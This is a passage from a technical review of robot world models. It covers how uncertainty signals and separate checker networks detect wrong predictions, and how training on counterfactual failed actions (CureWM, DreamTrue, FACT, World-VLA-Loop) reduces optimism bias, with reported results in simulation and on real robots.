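A late key is a good test of whether the signals can detect a shortcut, because the wall, the key and the lock are all familiar and only their timing is new. If the model removes the wall at frame 6, all three signals could stay low:

- **Round-trip residual.** A grid without a green wall is a familiar picture, so the autoencoder can decode it and encode it again with little change.
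- **Flow instability.** The learned rule gives a clear answer, so the estimate should settle quickly.
- **Variation between seeds.** Every seed leads to the same rule and the same missing wall.

In a similar case, from the experiments by Kang and colleagues, a blue ball always turned into a square. The model had seen blue squares in training, so the round-trip residual would probably be low and samples would probably agree. The error with the slow ball, which only occasionally reversed direction, might be easier to detect because different seeds could send the ball in different directions.

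The signals may not detect a late key, even though Hansen and Wang could fairly call it a gap in coverage because no training video contains one. The signals respond when something unfamiliar disturbs the model's computations, but a model that relies on the frame number may process a late key in the same way as an early one. Adding videos with late keys to the training data would probably help.

Their experiments don't settle this. The detection tests used new clips from familiar tasks, and the ten new tasks took place in new environments. The average round-trip residual was 3.86 in those environments and 1.33 in ten familiar tasks, so the signal responded to scenes that looked new. The redrawn maze comes closest to a new combination of familiar parts, but Hansen and Wang present it as an illustration and give no separate detection score for such cases. They caution that their results may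 not carry over to larger models or to real robots.

### Checking a prediction with a separate network

A separate network can check a prediction without using the world model's own confidence. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on about 500 recorded episodes from each of two simulated navigation environments, Wall and PointMaze. Their network works with a world model that predicts a single encoding, so it doesn't need several samples.

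During training, the network receives the encoding of the current frame and a noisy version of the real next encoding. It learns the direction and distance back to a likely next state. For example, suppose the agent's only possible next position is 3 and the world model predicts 3.2. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, the ideal network outputs

$$s = -\frac{3.2 - 3}{0.5^2} = -0.8.$$

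The size of $s$ indicates how implausible the prediction is. Adding $\sigma^2 s = -0.2$ to the prediction corrects it to 3. In practice the encoding has 196 parts, one for each patch of the picture, so the network can also show which patches are probably wrong.

Alrasheed and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median. MEND detected wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.801 in Wall and 0.691 in PointMaze, compared with 0.648 and 0.631 for a simple statistical model of valid states. Guessing would give 0.50. MEND was better at finding the wrong patches in PointMaze (0.874) than in Wall (0.712). Correcting a single prediction reduced the average error by only 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze, although it improved almost every prediction slightly.

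The corrections are small partly because MEND can't detect a wrong prediction that would be valid in other circumstances. If a world model is given the command to release an apple but predicts that the hand stays closed, MEND may not detect the error, because an apple in a closed hand is a possible next state. False successes caused by optimism bias would often be errors of this kind.

Alrasheed and colleagues tried a second check, in which a network infers the action from the predicted change and compares it with the real action. In Wall, its AUROC was 0.490, no better than guessing. They explain that the world model had used the real action, so even its wrong predictions were usually consistent with that action. The check might work better on a model that ignores the action, but they didn't test one.

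A separate network like MEND's could have an advantage in catching the vanishing wall because it compares the current and predicted encodings without receiving a frame number. It could reject the early fade if it learned from the recordings that the wall stays up while the key is away from the lock, but it might instead learn a different shortcut from the same recordings.

A robot can also compare the prediction with what its camera shows next. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes using such observations to estimate a world model's error while the robot operates, and using the estimate to correct overconfident judgments about safety. This comparison can reveal a wrong prediction even when every sample agreed on it, but only after the robot has acted.

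## Does training on failed actions repair a robot world model?

Training on failures has made world models better at distinguishing failing actions from successful ones, mainly on tasks close to those in the training data. The most detailed evidence comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues. They had proved that if the data contain only one action per situation, a model can fit them while ignoring the action, so they added other actions from the same starting points and the real outcomes of those actions. After this training, their models predicted success for far fewer failing actions. The improvement carried over unevenly to other tasks, and none of their experiments showed that it made a robot perform better.

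### How counterfactual replay works

To make a counterfactual replay, researchers alter a recorded action sequence, run it again from the same start and record what really happens. Xu, Hu and colleagues call their version CureWM:

1. They take a successful demonstration and choose the moment at which the alteration begins. All earlier actions stay the same.
2. They alter the later actions in one of MiraBench's six ways, such as a weaker grip, at several strengths.
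3. They execute every altered sequence in a simulator or on a real robot.
4. They add the failures and the surviving successes to the original training data, then fine-tune the model with its original loss.

Training on failed actions gives the model outcomes that its data lacked, which sampling existing recordings more evenly would not do. The model doesn't receive the successes and failures as explicit pairs.

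The third step matters because an altered action often still works. In the simulated test set, none of 56 sequences failed when the grip was slightly weaker (strength 0.4), but 40 failed at strength 0.6. At full strength, 158 of 336 altered sequences failed across all six types. MiraBench uses different robots and tasks, so these rates don't carry over directly, but they show that its assumption that altered actions always fail needs checking.

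### Measuring optimism and discrimination

Most of the simulated experiments use Cosmos Policy, a model that outputs actions, future images and a value, which should be high when the actions lead to success. The training target for the value is 0 for failed replays and, for successes, a reward that gets smaller the more steps remain.

Let $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ be a successful and a failing action sequence from the same situation $x_i$, and let $V_\theta$ be the predicted value. Value optimism is the share of failing sequences with a value above 0.5:

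$$\text{Optimism} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[V_\theta(x_i,a_i^-) > 0.5\right]$$

The success-failure gap is the average value of the successful sequences, $\bar{V}^+$, minus that of the failing ones, $\bar{V}^-$:

$$\text{Gap} = \bar{V}^+ - \bar{V}^-$$

Suppose a model gives every successful action a value of 0.65 and every failing action 0.62. Its optimism is 100% and its gap is 0.03. Subtracting 0.3 from every value lowers its optimism to 0%, but the model now rates every success as a failure too. The gap is still 0.03, so the model is no better at distinguishing successful actions from failing ones.

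AUROC also exposes this, because subtracting a constant doesn't change how often a success gets a higher value than a failure.

### Results in simulation

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark for robot arms with four groups of tasks. Xu, Hu and colleagues made 242 failed and 580 successful replays for one group, LIBERO-Goal. They trained the repaired model on these replays plus 2,000 official recordings, and a baseline model on the official recordings alone for the same number of steps. The table shows the change from the baseline to the repaired model.

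| Task group | Value optimism | Success-failure gap | AUROC | Successes rated as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

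Before the repair, the values contained almost no information about which actions would fail. The repaired model was clearly better on LIBERO-Goal, though it also gave more false alarms there. It improved less on Spatial and Object, and not noticeably on LIBERO-10.

LIBERO-10 also shows that low optimism can be misleading. The baseline's optimism was only 2.5%, but the model gave nearly every success a low value too. The shrinking reward may be the reason, since LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks and a success $n$ steps away has a target of about $0.99^n$, which drops below 0.5 after 69 steps. However, AUROC, which doesn't depend on the 0.5 threshold, was also near chance.

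The 30.2% optimism is the best result of four training runs. The other three had 37.6%, 40.9% and 43.0%, so the average of all four, about 38%, is a fairer estimate of what the method achieves.

The test scenes were also fairly familiar to the models. Xu, Hu and colleagues kept the test demonstrations out of the replays, but most of them were in the official recordings that every model trained on. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations that no model had trained on. Optimism on those 53 failures fell from 28.3% to 11.3%, but they came from just three demonstrations.

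### Did the model learn to recognise altered commands?

A model could become less optimistic by learning a new shortcut, such as "unusual commands mean failure". Training discourages this rule because some altered commands still succeed. Xu, Hu and colleagues also compared successes and failures with the same type and strength of alteration. The average AUROC within these groups rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so the model wasn't relying only on the type and strength of the alteration.

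Results for the separate types are less even:

| Alteration | AUROC, baseline → repaired | Successes rated as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 0.88 → 0.87 | 14.6% → 19.0% |
| Slip while carrying | 0.68 → 0.70 | 27.6% → 29.5% |
| Tremor during contact | 0.52 → 0.51 | 34.5% → 37.9% |
| Weak grip | 0.45 → 0.86 | 43.7% → 44.3% |
| Premature release | 0.57 → 0.78 | 42.1% → 42.9% |
| Tilted wrist | 0.41 → 0.72 | 35.0% → 68.4% |

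For weak grips and premature releases, the model became much better at spotting failures with hardly any more false alarms. For tilted wrists, the false-alarm rate nearly doubled, accounting for about 70% of the additional false alarms. The model may have partly learned that a tilted wrist means failure, even though most of the tilted sequences in the test succeeded.

When Xu, Hu and colleagues left one type of failure out of the replays, the repair carried over to some omitted types but not others. Optimism still fell from 51.6% to 22.6% in one group of premature-release failures. For tilted-wrist failures, it rose from 57.6% to 69.7% in one group and fell slightly in another.

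The generated images improved less than the values. On 231 of the test failures, value optimism fell from 72.7% to 28.1%, while the share of predicted images closer to the successful outcome fell only from 55.8% to 45.0%. With tilted wrists, value optimism fell from 93.9% to 24.5%, yet 81.6% of the images were still closer to the successful outcome. After training, the model often gave a low score to a future that its images still showed as a success. This may not matter if only the score is used, but a policy that receives the generated images would continue from the wrong scene.

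### Results on a physical robot

For the hardware tests, Xu, Hu and colleagues used Ctrl-World, which generates video and has no value output. They therefore measured whether the predicted final image was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure:

$$s(a) = d(\hat{z}(a), z^-) - d(\hat{z}(a), z^+)$$

Here $\hat{z}(a)$ is the encoding of the predicted image, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the encodings of the recorded success and failure, and $d$ is the mean squared distance. A positive score means the prediction looks more like the success.

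A robot arm had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. All models first adapted to the scene by training on successful demonstrations. The repaired model then trained on 90 failed replays, 24 successful replays and 31 unaltered successes, while the baseline trained only on the unaltered successes. Across two evaluations, the baseline made success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failing actions, and the repaired model did so for 10 of 30. A second repaired model did so for 12 of 30.

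In the first evaluation, the average score for failing actions fell from 0.184 to −0.027, while the score for successful actions hardly changed, from 0.249 to 0.224. If the model had simply learned to score every action lower, both scores would have fallen by similar amounts.

Three volunteers who didn't know which model had made each video also judged the predictions for 15 failing actions. By majority vote, 8 of the 15 videos from the scene-adapted model showed a success, compared with none of the 15 from the repaired model. By the distance measure, the counts for the same videos were 13 and 6, so that measure probably overstates how many predictions a person would see as successes. The volunteers did not judge the baseline behind the figure of 27 of 30. For successful actions, they saw a success in 3 of 5 videos before the repair and 5 of 5 after it, so there was no sign that the repaired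 model predicted failure regardless of the action.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment has some important weaknesses:

- **The training sets differed in size.** The repaired model learned from 145 recordings and the baseline from 31. Adding the 24 successful replays to the baseline's data didn't reduce its 15 success-like predictions out of 15 in the first evaluation, but that still left a large difference in the amount of data.
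- **The type of alteration nearly gave away the outcome.** Every weak grip, premature release and slip failed on the real robot. Only tilted wrists produced any successes. The test therefore can't show whether the model knows how weak a grip has to be before the cup falls.
- **The second evaluation needed extra training.** At first, three of the four models drew the scene too poorly to pass a quality check. Xu, Hu and colleagues trained all four on more successful demonstrations before measuring again.
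- **The repair didn't transfer to a second object.** Training on failed attempts to pick up a cube slightly lowered the scores for failing cube actions. Training on the cup failures instead gave no benefit.

### Altered demonstrations or fresh failures?

Developers could also collect failures by running a policy until it makes mistakes, but this takes many attempts when the policy is good. Xu, Hu and colleagues ran 8,000 simulated episodes to get 238 failures, whereas 810 altered demonstrations had produced 242.

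They then compared the two kinds of failure as training data. Two models each trained for 7,500 steps on 140 distinct failures, with the same number from each task, plus the same 580 successful replays. A third model trained only on the official recordings.

| Failures added | Optimism | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
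| From the policy | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| From altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy failures lowered the values of failing actions by 0.049, but it also lowered those of successful actions by 0.038, so the model had mostly learned to assign lower values to actions in general. Training on the altered demonstrations lowered the values of failing actions by 0.131 and those of successful ones by only 0.010.

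One possible explanation is that an altered demonstration shares its first actions with a success, which makes it easier to see which change caused the failure. Of the 140 policy failures, 69 had a recorded success from the same starting state, but the actions differed from the first step. Xu, Hu and colleagues don't credit the shared actions alone, because the two sets also differed in the kinds of failure, when the failures happened and which situations they covered.

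The test probably favoured the model trained on altered demonstrations, because all the test failures were made with the same six alterations and only that model had trained on failures of this kind. Testing both models on new policy failures would show how much of the advantage remains.

The surviving successes seem to help as well. Without them, optimism was 43.4% and 49.0% in two runs, compared with 30.2% to 43.0% in the four full runs. Replacing them with successful replays of other demonstrations gave 44.8% and 60.1%. But the best run without them was only 0.4 percentage points worse than the worst full run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

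### When lower optimism is only pessimism

Xu, Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of skipping the check of real outcomes. They trained a model with all the altered sequences labelled as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded.

On the failures in the training data, this model seemed better than the model with correct labels, with an optimism of 10.3% compared with 16.9%. But its average value for successful actions in the training data was only 0.147, because it had learned to expect failure from almost everything there. On the held-out failures, it did worse than the model with correct labels, with an optimism of 57.9% compared with 30.2% and a gap of 0.103 compared with 0.282.

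MiraBench's automated bias test would not detect this kind of pessimism, because a model that predicts failure for both the original and the altered action counts as biased towards success.

### Better predictions without better control

A world model can help a robot choose between actions, and pessimism makes no difference to that choice. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) measures the cost of bad choices as regret, the difference between the expected result of the best available action and that of the actions a planner chooses:

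$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mu(X,a^*(X)) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\,\mu(X,a)\right]$$

Here $\mu(X,a)$ is the expected result of action $a$ in scene $X$, $a^*$ is the best action and $\pi$ is the planner. Suppose one grasp succeeds 90% of the time and another 40%, but the model assigns them values of 0.80 and 0.85. The planner then chooses the worse grasp, and the regret is 0.5. Subtracting 0.3 from both values changes neither the choice nor the regret. The regret falls only if the model ranks the grasps correctly.

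CureWM ranked successes and failures better, but Xu, Hu and colleagues found no statistically clear gain when a robot used the values to choose among several candidate actions. On LIBERO, average task success was 98.7% for the released model, 96.8% for the baseline and 96.6% for the repaired model. The baseline was already so high that it left little room for improvement.

In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, training on failed actions could reduce performance. After 5,000 steps of training that included failed and successful grasps, the success-failure gap had risen from 0.017 to 0.067. But the robot opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23, down from 30. After 20,000 steps, these counts had risen to 26 and 29, and the gap had shrunk to 0.034.

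Part of the reason is that Cosmos Policy produces actions as well as predictions, so training on a failed sequence also teaches it to imitate the failure. When Xu, Hu and colleagues switched off the imitation loss for failed sequences, the robot opened the drawer in 20 of 30 attempts and closed the door in all 30. But the gap was smaller, at 0.031.

They haven't tested whether the repaired models rank different policies correctly, which is one of the main uses of a robot world model.

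### Three other ways to learn from failure

Other teams have trained on failed actions in different ways. In each case, the team that built the model also produced the evidence about failures.

| Method | Source of failing actions | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| CureWM | Altered demonstrations | Execution in a simulator or on a robot |
| DreamTrue | Altered recordings, not executed | A network that looks for visible defects in generated video |
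| FACT | Failed attempts | Recorded video and a lower progress score |
| World-VLA-Loop | Near misses | Recorded video and a success label |

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on altered actions without having a robot carry them out. It changes where the gripper ends up in a recorded movement and has the world model generate several videos of the result. A second network scores each video for defects, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it, and reinforcement learning makes the better videos more likely. The scoring network learned from human labels on about 28,000 generated videos and from real videos, which served as examples without defects.

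Three annotators, who didn't know which model had made each video, judged 160 videos predicted for altered actions. The share with an implausible interaction fell from 48.1% to 6.3% after this training. Another model, GE-Sim 2.0, had a share of 7.5% without the training, and the difference from 6.3% is well within the margin of error. A video without visible defects can still show the wrong outcome, such as a gripper holding an object that would slip in reality. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem for scenes where the camera's view is limited.

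A second test compared the predictions with actual outcomes in the RoboTwin simulator. Four policies made 240 attempts, of which 144 failed. The average error in the estimated success rates was 12.92 percentage points for Ctrl-World and 7.08 for DreamTrue. DreamTrue showed a false success in 12 of the failed attempts, compared with 26 for Ctrl-World. It also missed slightly fewer real successes (11 compared with 13), so it wasn't just more biased toward predicting failure.

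This is useful evidence because the simulator determined the right answers. But the test compares two different models, and DreamTrue had also trained on RoboTwin recordings. Li, Li and colleagues didn't include a version of DreamTrue from before the training on altered actions, so the test doesn't measure how much that training contributed. DreamTrue also ranked first in an outside competition, the AgiBot World Challenge 2026, but this scored visual quality, scene consistency and action following, not how well models predict failures.

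*FACT* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes failed attempts when training a model that chooses actions and predicts their results. The model's predictions of video and task progress depend on the action the robot carries out. According to the code's documentation, failed attempts don't contribute to the imitation loss, but they still teach the model what a failure looks like and to give it a lower progress score.

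They report that performance improves as they add failure data, both in simulation and on real two-armed robots, and that the model predicts fewer false successes. Two members of the team, Hansen and Wang, also wrote the study that attributes hallucination to poor coverage, so the two works aren't independent support for the same idea. The RoboCasa experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues gives some outside support for leaving failures out of the imitation loss, but it used a different model and didn't evaluate FACT.

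*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on attempts that almost succeed, since these are the hardest to tell from successes. The team fine-tuned a world model on roughly 50 successes and 50 near misses per task. The model also learned to predict success or failure from its internal encoding of the video. Including the near misses raised the share of its videos that showed the right outcome from 60% to 92% and from 66% to 90% on two simulated tasks, and from 54% to 90% on a real robot.

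If about half of the test cases were failures, a model that always predicted success would score 50%, so the lower scores are consistent with a strong optimism bias. However, the scores don't distinguish false successes from false failures. Leaving out the near misses also removed about half of the training data.

Liu, Bai and colleagues then used the world model to train a policy. In one round, the policy learned to move in front of a cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model misjudged the result of that movement. They ran the policy on the real robot, added the recordings to the training data and repeated the process. After two rounds, the policy's success rate rose from 13.3% to 50.0% at placing a cup and from 26.7% to 53.3% at pushing a cube. Each rate was measured over 30 attempts on the real robot.

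Those are real gains in control, which CureWM has not shown. But Liu, Bai and colleagues measured only how removing near misses affected the predictions. They didn't train a policy in a world model that had learned from successes alone, so it is unclear how much of the robot's improvement came from the failures.
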